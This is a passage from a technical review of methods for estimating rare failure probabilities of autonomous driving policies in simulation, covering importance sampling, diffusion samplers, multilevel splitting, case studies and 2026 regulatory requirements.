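Delecki and colleagues propose a method that learns a separate bell curve of disturbances for each state. A neural network takes the current state and returns the curve's centre and spread, so the search can push a pendulum left when it leans left and right when it leans right.

The network trains on a near-failure signal that gives partial credit to runs close to failure. The algorithm keeps a set of promising runs and replaces them with new ones that are more probable or closer to failure, relative to how often the proposal produces them. The network then learns to imitate this set. All the runs go into the final estimate, each weighted according to the version of the network that produced it. Only actual failures add to the estimate, so the signal guides the search without changing the quantity being estimated.

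The table shows the average relative error over ten trials of 50,000 runs, with the standard deviation between trials. The crosswalk driver was the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model, which failed in 5.9 of every 100,000 ordinary runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −39% ± 99 | +15% ± 36 |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% ± 5 | −22% ± 11 |
| Earlier method with reinforcement learning | −41% ± 28 | −26% ± 55 |
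| State-dependent proposal | −4% ± 6 | −2% ± 13 |

The cross-entropy method did worse, partly because it used the same proposal in every state. At the crosswalk, it scattered the pedestrian's movements widely, while the state-dependent proposal made the pedestrian slow down and stay in front of the car longer. The results are strong for a 100-step problem, and Delecki and colleagues checked them against 10 million ordinary runs. But a single bell curve per state can still miss a failure mode if two very different disturbances in the same state both lead to failure.

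### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can represent more complicated sets of failures. They turn random noise into a finished sample through many small corrections. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains such a model to produce sequences of disturbances, using how close each run in the training data came to failure as an input. The model can therefore learn from near misses and then generate new runs with that input set to failure. On a toy problem, adding the input halved the number of training rounds.

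*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares failures generated by a diffusion model at an intersection with failures found by ordinary sampling. The diffusion model scored 0.80 for coverage, a measure of how much of the true set of failures the samples reach. It scored 0.89 for density, a measure of how closely the samples match the regions where true failures are common, while the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. When the other car came from the west, the cross-entropy method missed two regions that were prominent among the true failures.

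A diffusion model can miss modes too. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a four-way intersection where the Intelligent Driver Model controlled both vehicles. Failures were much more common when the other car came from the north, so those cases soon dominated the training data, and a single model overlooked failures involving cars from other directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved the problem. A tester can likewise estimate the failure probability separately for each direction, then average the estimates, weighting each by how often that direction occurs. This works only for differences the tester knows about in advance.

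Good coverage is not enough to produce a failure probability. Many different paths through the noise can lead to the same sequence of disturbances, so calculating q(x) means adding up the probabilities of all those paths. A tester who can't calculate q(x) has no importance weights, and the generated failures then show how a policy fails but not how often. The tester needs either an approximation of q(x) or a method that doesn't use weights, such as multilevel splitting.

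## Estimating failure probability through successive near-failure levels

Multilevel splitting estimates a failure probability without importance weights. The tester leaves the disturbance model unchanged, abandons runs that stay far from failure, and starts several new runs from each one that comes close. The main reason to use it, given in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024), is that importance weights become less reliable as the number of disturbances grows.

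### From 8 metres to contact

A pedestrian can't touch the car without first coming within 8 metres of it, then 4, then 2. The probability of contact is therefore a product:

P(contact) = P(8 m) × P(4 m | 8 m) × P(2 m | 4 m) × P(contact | 2 m),

where P(4 m | 8 m) is the chance that a run which has come within 8 metres goes on to come within 4. Suppose that each factor is one in ten. The tester estimates them in turn:

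1. Run 1,000 ordinary simulations. About 100 come within 8 metres.
2. Save the complete state of each of those 100 at the moment it crosses the 8-metre level.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh disturbances from the disturbance model. About 100 come within 4 metres.
4. Do the same from 4 metres and then from 2 metres. In the last round, about 100 runs end in contact.

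The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the runs in a round are independent, each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The four variances add up to about 0.036, which gives a relative error of 19%. Plain sampling with the same 4,000 runs would produce 0.4 failures on average, and it would take about 280,000 runs to match that error. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a failure probability of 1 in 100 million, eight such levels and 8,000 runs would give a relative error of 27%, again assuming independent runs.

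In practice the error is usually larger, because runs that start from the same saved state share a past and are not independent.

The near-failure signal, here the closest approach, only decides which runs to continue. Setting the levels at 10, 5 and 1 metres would change the probability for each level but not the product of these probabilities, provided that every failure passes through all the levels and the last round counts real failures. A tester who stops at "closer than half a metre" has estimated the probability of coming that close instead of the probability of failure.

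Åsljung (2022) points out in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* that only the order in which the signal ranks the runs matters. Distance and inverse distance therefore select the same runs. A run also gains nothing by staying close to the car for a long time, so splitting avoids the accumulated rewards that led some search agents to produce near misses instead of failures.

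### Branching a run or changing its inputs

Branching needs a simulator that can resume from a saved state with new randomness. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) says most step-by-step simulators can do this. For a learned driving policy, the saved state must include anything the policy retains from earlier camera frames. If the simulator can't save all this, the tester can replay the recorded disturbances, as go-explore does, but must then simulate the earlier part of the run again.

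Subset simulation, as driving researchers use it, changes the inputs of a whole run instead. It suits tests in which all the inputs, such as the weather and the vehicles' starting positions, are fixed at the start. The algorithm takes a run that reached the current level, alters its inputs slightly and simulates it again from the beginning. If the new inputs are less likely than the old ones under the disturbance model, it accepts them with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old. It also rejects any new run that doesn't reach the level. After either kind of rejection, it counts the old run again. After enough repetitions of this procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the runs follow the disturbance model restricted to runs that reach the level.

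Testers rarely know in advance what distance a tenth of the runs will reach. Adaptive versions of both methods rank the runs after each round and place the next level so that a fixed share, often 10%, passes it. A smaller share means fewer rounds but makes each factor harder to estimate.

### Which versions are unbiased

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proved that adaptive splitting with branching is unbiased for any signal and any number of runs. The proof covers systems whose next state depends only on the current state and fresh randomness, so it applies to a driving simulator if the saved state is complete.

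It also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The correct algorithm discards all the runs that tie for the lowest score. In one test, where the true probability was 1.2 in 10 billion, a faulty version discarded exactly one run per round, even when several tied, and its average estimate was about 86 times too low. Another faulty version also let new runs start from a state exactly at the level instead of beyond it, and gave about half the true value. Ties are common in driving tests. Time to collision, for example, gives the same value to every run in which the vehicles never approach each other.

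The usual adaptive form of subset simulation is only approximately unbiased. Norden and colleagues call their version unbiased and cite a proof in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014). That proof assumes that each new run is an exact draw from the disturbance model restricted to the current level. Making a limited number of small changes to an existing run doesn't produce such a draw, because the new run still resembles the old one. The bias normally shrinks as the number of runs per level grows.

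### How a poor signal hides a failure mode

As with importance weights, an unbiased method can still give a wrong answer almost every time. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues simulated a particle that moves at random between two valleys connected by an upper and a lower route. They estimated the probability, about 1.7 in a billion, that it reaches the far valley before falling back into the near one. The upper route accounts for about 70% of that probability.

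They ran two million campaigns with each signal, and each campaign followed 100 paths at a time. The table covers the campaigns in which at least one path reached the far valley.

| Signal | Only upper route found | Only lower route found | Both found | Average estimate, upper only | Average estimate, lower only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 45% | 52% | 3% | 2.7 per billion | 2.3 per billion |
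| Position from left to right | 0.08% | 98% | 2% | 2,300 per billion | 0.55 per billion |

With the left-to-right signal, a tester who ran one campaign would almost certainly find only the lower route and estimate the failure probability at about a third of its true value. Roughly one campaign in 1,250 would give an estimate more than 1,000 times too high. A tester who repeated the campaign 20 times would probably get 20 similar answers, all too low, which researchers call apparent bias.

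Only 3% of the successful campaigns that used the better signal found both routes, so a reasonable estimate of failure probability can still come with an incomplete list of failure modes.

The trouble came from having two routes, not from the rarity of the event. In a second landscape with only one route, four signals performed about equally well. When a change in the landscape created two routes, the one signal that treated them differently became much less reliable. The same can happen in driving if a signal ranks the early stages of one kind of crash below those of another. Åsljung warns that a signal's values must be comparable across types of scenario, or the search will neglect some types.

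The ideal signal is the probability of failure from the current state. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) found in experiments that this signal kept the variance close to the theoretical ideal, while a simple linear signal could raise it far above that level. Testers don't know that probability, so Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with several signals until the confidence intervals overlap. For a much rarer event in the two-route landscape, the estimates from three signals still differed after six million campaigns.

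Another useful check is to trace the final failures back to the first round. In one small campaign, all 20 surviving paths descended from two of the original ones, so they provided far less information than 20 independent paths would.

### Gradual approaches and sudden errors

The four-level example works because each collision develops in stages. A pedestrian drifts toward the road, the car brakes a little late, and the gap closes. At every level, some runs can still either end in a collision or avoid one, and new disturbances determine which runs reach the next level.

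Now suppose that another 1 in 10,000 runs ends in a different collision, raising the total failure probability to 2 in 10,000. In these runs, the car's detector loses the pedestrian at 40 metres and never recovers, so the car drives straight on. Before the error, these runs look the same as ordinary ones. New runs that branch off at 8 metres start too late to include the error, so the method can find this failure only among its first 1,000 runs.

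In about 90% of campaigns, the error doesn't occur in the first 1,000 simulations, and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000. In most of the others, it occurs once. That run and all its descendants then pass every level, which raises the estimate to about 11 in 10,000. For this kind of failure, the tester has in effect run only 1,000 plain simulations, although the campaign used 4,000.

A signal that responds to detection problems before the distance changes could help. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived such a warning from the internal representations of three learned driving policies. For one of them, DriveTransformer, they used it to predict serious failures two seconds ahead. It scored a moment before a failure higher than a safe moment 83% of the time, compared with 72% for a measure of how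 consistent the policy's output was over time. They designed the warning for monitoring a car as it drives and did not use it for splitting. It also requires access to the policy's internals, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

Changing the inputs of a whole run can make some perception errors easier to approach gradually. Norden and colleagues used this kind of splitting on OpenPilot, whose perception is learned but whose planner is not. Each run placed OpenPilot and five other vehicles on a one-kilometre stretch of highway in CARLA and lasted at most ten seconds. The inputs were 426 numbers that set the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers.

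As in the highway tests by O'Kelly and colleagues, the shortest time to collision in each run served as both the search signal and the measure of failure. The failure threshold was 0.1 seconds, so the estimate includes some runs without contact.

OpenPilot failed in about 1 in 10,000 runs. At an average speed of 20 metres per second, that is one failure every 1,250 miles. The reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs, which would contain about 16 failures, so the reference value itself has an error of roughly 25%.

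Norden and colleagues repeated the splitting seven times, with 450 initial runs each time, and compared it with plain sampling that used the same number of simulations. For failures below 0.1 seconds, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10. In the four-level example, which has the same failure probability, the ideal reduction is a factor of about 70. The reduction was probably smaller here because successive runs were similar, although a variance based on seven repetitions is also very uncertain. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, plain sampling did better.

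Norden and colleagues' main claim is that their method needs a hundredth of the usual simulations. This reduction comes from an extra step, in which they trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found, then used it as a proposal distribution with importance weights. Their comparison fairly includes the splitting runs in the new method's simulation count. But if splitting misses a failure mode, the generative model has no examples of it to learn from.

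The failures formed four groups, which combined sunlight or rain with a low or high difference in speed between the vehicles. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the vehicle ahead, but the planner made little use of it. The planner relied on an average position that had shifted forward, and the car accelerated into the vehicle.

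Such an error can look sudden on the road, but the height of the sun was one of the search's inputs, so the algorithm could move the sun gradually toward the angle that caused the error. This probably helped it find failures that branching on distance would have reached too late. This approach works only if the tester has included the cause of the error among the inputs and small changes to it visibly affect the signal. CARLA had no radar model, so a car with radar might have avoided some of these crashes.

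### Close agreement on the wrong answer

In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) compared subset simulation with an unusually large reference from plain sampling. They tested a hand-written cruise controller, not a learned policy, against vehicles cutting in ahead of it. They limited the controller's view to 30 metres because the full version failed too rarely for plain sampling to provide a reference. The signal combined the share of the car's braking power needed to avoid a crash with the speed of any impact.

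| Injury | Subset simulation, mean of 36 campaigns | Standard deviation | 193 million plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 21 per million | 2.5 | 6.6 per million |
| Critical or worse | 2.2 per million | 0.28 | 0.53 per million |

The campaigns agreed with each other to within about 13%, yet their averages were three and four times the reference values. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that subset simulation reaches extremely violent crashes that plain sampling misses, but such crashes can't explain much of the difference. A type of crash that never appeared in 193 million plain runs almost certainly has a probability below 0.016 per million, which is about 1% of the smaller gap.

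The weights more likely caused at least part of the error. The printed formula is for a tenth of the runs passing each level, but the first round kept only a twentieth. If the software used the formula unchanged, this mismatch alone would roughly double both estimates. The first round kept so few because only about 6% of its runs produced a meaningful braking value, and the signal could not rank the rest.

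Each campaign took about 96,000 runs. Plain sampling would need at most about 11 million to estimate the risk of serious injury with a standard deviation of 12%. The reduction at equal precision is therefore roughly a hundredfold, before accounting for the bias, whereas Gyllenhammar and colleagues put it at more than a thousandfold.

The choice of signal seems to have mattered less in an earlier test of a cruise controller in the same kind of scenario. Åsljung, Zandén and colleagues (2021) found in *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation* that all the signals they tried gave results fairly close to the reference, though those that measured how near the car was to an unavoidable collision did slightly better.

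### Learned driving policies

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a version with softer levels and used it to compare two learned navigation systems. Ordinary splitting discards a run that falls just short of a level. Their method instead multiplies its probability by

exp(−β × shortfall),

where the shortfall is the signal's distance from the failure threshold and β increases from round to round. With β at 0.5, a run that misses by 4 metres keeps about 14% of its weight. This gives a promising but slower-developing failure more time to emerge. The method also uses the signal's gradient, which shows how to change the inputs to bring a run closer to failure. A tester with a black-box simulator has to approximate that gradient with a surrogate model.

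More recent work on learned policies has concentrated on finding failures. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature with 21 practitioners at a car company and selected 16 studies on testing end-to-end driving systems. One of them, by Ji and colleagues (2025), used subset simulation with real car-following data. Song and colleagues classify the main aim of all 16 as generating critical scenarios. The practitioners gave equal priority to how to argue that such testing is complete, but the review found only one relevant study on this.

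## Reporting a failure rate and what it leaves out

Importance weights and multilevel splitting can each give an unbiased failure probability, but a tester can still spoil the result through decisions made before or after the sampling. Working in this order avoids most of the trouble:

1. Write down the failure set, the disturbance model, the source of the starting scenes, and the versions of the driving policy and the simulator.
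2. Spend part of the budget on discovery, using shaped rewards and several near-failure signals to find as many failure modes as possible.
3. Freeze the search agent or, for splitting, the near-failure signal and the rule for placing levels.
4. Fix the number of estimation runs, draw them fresh and leave the discovery runs out of the count.
5. Run a separate batch of plain samples as a check.

### Fixing the failure set in advance

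A tester who decides which crashes count as failures after watching them can unintentionally lower the failure rate. If an estimate is based on 12 equally weighted crashes and the tester then excludes four as unavoidable, the rate falls by a third. The exclusions may be correct, but few testers search as hard for reasons to add crashes. If the definition of failure has to change, the report should give the rate under both the old and new definitions.

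The law supplies some ready-made definitions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists when such a vehicle must avoid hitting someone who cuts in. The listed values follow the formula

minimum time to collision = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the hardest braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 kilometres per hour, the car must avoid the collision if the time to collision at the cut-in is above 1.41 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, which can't brake as hard, the threshold is 3.05 seconds. A crash after a cut-in at two seconds is therefore a failure for the car but not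 for the bus. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A manufacturer may use other parameters but has to document and defend them.

### Dividing the budget

While searching for failures, the tester can change the reward halfway through, restart from stored crashes or stop after a lucky find, because none of these runs enters the failure-rate estimate. The estimation runs have to follow a plan that the tester fixed before seeing their results.

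A tester can use a small pilot with the frozen proposal distribution to plan the number of estimation runs. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so if 5,000 pilot runs give an error of 32%, reducing it to 10% takes about 50,000. The tester should leave the pilot out of the final estimate because its result determined the number of later runs. For a failure probability of 2 in 100,000, plain sampling would need about five million runs to reach the same precision, so the tester can spend many runs searching for failures and still use fewer in total. However, a pilot that misses a failure mode will suggest too few runs, and the tester can't detect this from the pilot results alone.

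Testers usually try several shaping terms and may be tempted to report only the rate from whichever did best, which biases the result. Suppose five terms each give an unbiased estimate of the same failure probability with a relative error of 50%, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. A tester who reports the highest estimate, because that term seemed to expose the most risk, will overstate the failure rate by 58% on average. A company that reports the lowest, most flattering estimate will understate it by the same amount.

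Choosing the estimate with the smallest error bar favours low estimates, although the rule seems neutral. As in the earlier example with two failure modes, a campaign that misses a mode can produce a very narrow interval, so the rule would select its estimate over the one with a wide interval from a campaign that found the mode.

The bias disappears if the tester picks the shaping term on the discovery runs, by any criterion, and then estimates the failure rate on fresh runs. Another option is to keep all five frozen proposals and draw each run from one of them at random. Each weight is then p(x) divided by the average of the five proposal probabilities. This is at most five times the weight under any single proposal, so one bad shaping term does limited damage.

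### Checking the estimate with plain samples

If the failure probability is p, the chance that N independent plain runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

One failure raises the bound to 4.7/N and two raise it to 6.3/N.

The runs have to be independent in everything that matters to failure, including the starting scene. Suppose one scene in 100 is dangerous and the tester runs 50 scenes 200 times each. There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 is dangerous, and more repetitions of the same scenes won't change that. The 10,000 runs support a bound on the failure rate for those 50 scenes only.

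Plain samples are much better at exposing overestimates than underestimates. The table assumes 10,000 plain runs.

| Guided estimate | True failure probability | Likely result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No failures | The estimate is too high, since it predicted ten |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No failures | None, since the estimate also predicted no failures |
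| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About ten failures | The estimate is far too low |

In the second row, the estimate is ten times too low, and the check has about a 90% chance of missing the error. The tester would need 300,000 plain runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and the guided search was meant to avoid running that many. Still, a single failure among the 10,000 runs would be a serious warning, because a true probability of 1 in 1,000,000 would produce one only 1% of the time. The tester should then look up how likely the frozen proposal was to draw that run. If the proposal would almost never draw it, the search has probably missed a failure mode.

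### Doubling the assumed noise

Importance weights correct for the difference between the search and the disturbance model, but not for any difference between that model and the real world, which can be very large for rare events.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whenever its sensor places the pedestrian more than two metres too far to one side. The tester assumes the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, so a failure requires an error of more than four standard deviations.

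| Assumed standard deviation | Failures per 100,000 runs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 3.2 | |
| 0.55 m | 14 | 4.4 times |
| 0.60 m | 43 | 14 times |
| 1.00 m | 2,275 | 718 times |

Perfect sampling would reproduce each of these figures to any precision, but at most one of them is correct for the real sensor. A wrong assumption about the noise distorts the estimate more when the failure is rarer. If the crash required an error of 2.5 metres, doubling the assumed noise would multiply its probability by about 22,000.

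The failure rate depends as much on assumptions about the timing of the noise as on its size. Suppose a crash requires ten successive errors of more than one standard deviation in the same direction. If the simulator draws a new error at every step, the crash happens once in 100 million attempts. If glare or fog holds the error constant for all ten steps, the crash happens in 16% of attempts.

Published driving tests seldom change the disturbance model and re-estimate the failure probability. Wu and colleagues come closest. They changed the surrounding traffic without running a search, and the collision rate of the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model rose about 13-fold. In Moss's highway experiment with the same driver, heavier sensor noise raised the hit rate of an ordinary search about 35-fold, but the failure probability may have changed by a larger or smaller factor.

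A tester can fit the disturbance model to data instead of guessing it. Moss and colleagues did this in their risk assessment because many simulators don't provide the probability of a disturbance. Camera images and laser scans have too many dimensions to model directly, so they modelled errors in the perception software's outputs, such as a vehicle's position, as a function of the true situation. But they collected those errors by running a simulator, so any mistake in the simulated sensors carries over to the fitted model. A fit to a modest number of runs also gives little information about errors four or five standard deviations out, where the failures occur.

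The tester can measure how much the estimated failure rate depends on the disturbance model without running new simulations. To get an estimate under a second plausible model, p₂(x), the tester replaces each run's weight with p₂(x)/q(x). This requires a log of every disturbance and its probability under the proposal q. The new estimate becomes unreliable if the second model favours disturbances that the proposal seldom drew, so the tester should recompute the effective sample size with the new weights.

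### When the simulator differs from the road

The weights can't reveal or correct a mistake in the simulator's physics, because the physics cancels out of them. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 6 metres per second squared and the real ones at 5.4. From 15 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 18.8 metres and the real one in 20.8. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time but the real one hits it.

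The opposite error is a crash that happens only because a simulator is crude. Koren and colleagues' method for transferring crashes from a crude simulator to a detailed one also filters these out. It works backward from the impact and discards the crash as spurious if five starting points in a row produce no failure. In one test, the crude simulator advanced in steps of 0.5 seconds and the detailed one in steps of 0.1 seconds. Transferring a crash took 15,230 steps in the detailed simulator, compared with 44,800 for a new search. In another test, the crude simulator left out the filter that smooths the car's measurements of the pedestrian, and the transfer took 2,750 steps instead of 44,800. Both tests used a hand-written driving policy.

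This method removes false failures with little computation. It cannot find real failures that the crude simulator misses, because it starts only from crashes that the crude simulator produced. Both simulators can also share a fault, which only tests with a physical car can reveal. Those tests should include safe runs as well as crashes, since a simulator that underestimates danger will have recorded some real failures as safe runs.

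### Hand-picked scenes and retrained policies

Moss and colleagues took their scenarios from situations that frequently lead to collisions, drawing on a US crash database. That is sensible for finding failures, but the average over such scenes is not a rate for ordinary driving. To get one, the tester needs to know how often each kind of scene occurs:

failures per hour = sum over kinds of scene of (scenes per hour × failure probability per scene).

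Suppose a car meets six cut-ins an hour, each with a failure probability of 2 in 100,000, and makes one difficult left turn every two hours, with a failure probability of 50 in 100,000. The cut-ins contribute 12 failures per 100,000 hours and the left turns 25, for a total of 37. This total leaves out failures in any kind of scene that was not listed, however dangerous.

An estimate also applies only to the version of the driving policy that was tested. The tester can reuse the frozen proposal on a retrained policy and still get an unbiased estimate, but a single campaign can easily miss new faults, as can replaying saved disturbances in regression testing. If the developer trained the policy on the discovered crashes, avoiding them when they are replayed is weak evidence that the policy is safer in general.

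Repeated testing brings back the selection problem. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a policy, each with a true failure probability of 3 in 10,000, and releases the first to complete 10,000 plain runs without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The company should report how many versions it tested and test the released version again on a fresh set of runs.

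### What regulators asked for by late 2026

The EU's rules on simulation have been in force since 2022. Under the European Commission regulation, the tests for approving a vehicle may not rest solely on computer simulations, and the approval authority must carry out or witness a set of physical tests. A manufacturer that uses simulation has to:

- store every version of the simulation software that produced data for certification, and trace each result to its version and settings
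- report the variance of any model with random elements and be able to rerun it exactly
- find the parameters that affect the results most by a sensitivity analysis
- estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, carry it through to the results and add safety margins where needed.

All this goes into a "simulation handbook" that the authority can audit. The regulation draws on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to decide which tools need the full assessment.

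These requirements cover much of what weights can't correct. However, the regulation sets no numerical limit on how far a simulator may differ from reality, and the manufacturer proposes and justifies its own tolerance. The credibility rules also contain nothing specific to guided search, so a company could validate its simulator properly and still present a search hit rate as a failure rate.

A footnote in the regulation suggests an indicative target of 1 fatality per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the 3/N rule, showing this with plain sampling alone would take 30 million hours without a fatality, or about 11 billion ten-second runs. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on the vehicles' performance and show that it is consistent with the earlier assessment. These reports are the regulation's most direct check on a mistaken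 disturbance model, although evidence about rare failures will accumulate slowly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, up from 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type. It left the rules on simulation credibility unchanged.

Countries voted on worldwide rules in June 2026. UN News (2026) reported that they require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria. The rules come in two forms. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognize each other's approvals. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), its text reached the Secretary-General on 28 July and counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months of notification, so it was still pending in early December. (An existing United Nations regulation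 on driver assistance, No. 171, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.)

The other is a global technical regulation, which each country has to bring into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes an amendment requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Drafting text on the same site would also let an assessor vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges to check whether the manufacturer's evidence is representative, which would help guard against hand-picked scenes.

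The United States took part in this work without committing to the result. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, explains that a country can decline to adopt the regulation if it gives its reasons in writing. In July, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reported that the agency had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving, and described its crash reporting and its exemptions from existing vehicle standards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working group in January that a national regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

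### A sample report entry

Researchers have no common format for reporting failure rates. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies and ten earlier surveys on generating driving tests and listed the lack of standardized metrics as one of the field's persistent gaps. The entry below, for an invented campaign, gives the figures a reader needs to judge a failure rate.

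| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Driving policy | Learned motorway driver, version 4.2, the only version tested |
| Simulator | Version 11.3, steps of 0.1 s; stopping distances 4% shorter than in 120 track tests |
| Starting scenes | Random draws from 60,000 recorded motorway cut-ins |
| Failure set | Contact with a vehicle that cut in above the EU time-to-collision threshold |
| Disturbance model | Other vehicle's acceleration, fitted to the recordings; bell-shaped position error, standard deviation 0.5 m, new at each step |
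| Discovery | 40,000 runs, three near-failure signals, seven failure modes |
| Search hit rate | 31% of discovery runs, not used in the estimate |
| Estimation | 50,000 fresh runs from a frozen proposal, a fifth of them plain samples |
| Failure probability | 2.0 per 100,000 cut-ins, 95% interval 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Weights of failing runs | Effective sample size 100; largest weight 4% of the total |
| Plain check | No failures in 100,000 separate runs, 95% upper bound 3.0 per 100,000 |
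| Position error 20% smaller or larger | 0.3 or 9 per 100,000 |
| Brakes weakened to match the track | 2.7 per 100,000, standard error 0.6, from 10,000 further runs |
| Rate per hour | 12 per 100,000 hours, at six cut-ins an hour |
| Not covered | Other kinds of scene, sensor errors that persist over time, later versions |

The plain check found no failures, which is consistent with the estimate, since a check with two expected failures would find none about 14% of the time. The check's upper bound of 3.0 per 100,000 cut-ins also covers failure modes that the search missed, as long as the disturbance model is right. But a 20% change in the assumed position error moves the estimate far outside its 95% interval, so a one-line summary of this campaign should give the range from 0.3 to 9 per 100,000 as well as the central estimate of 2.0.
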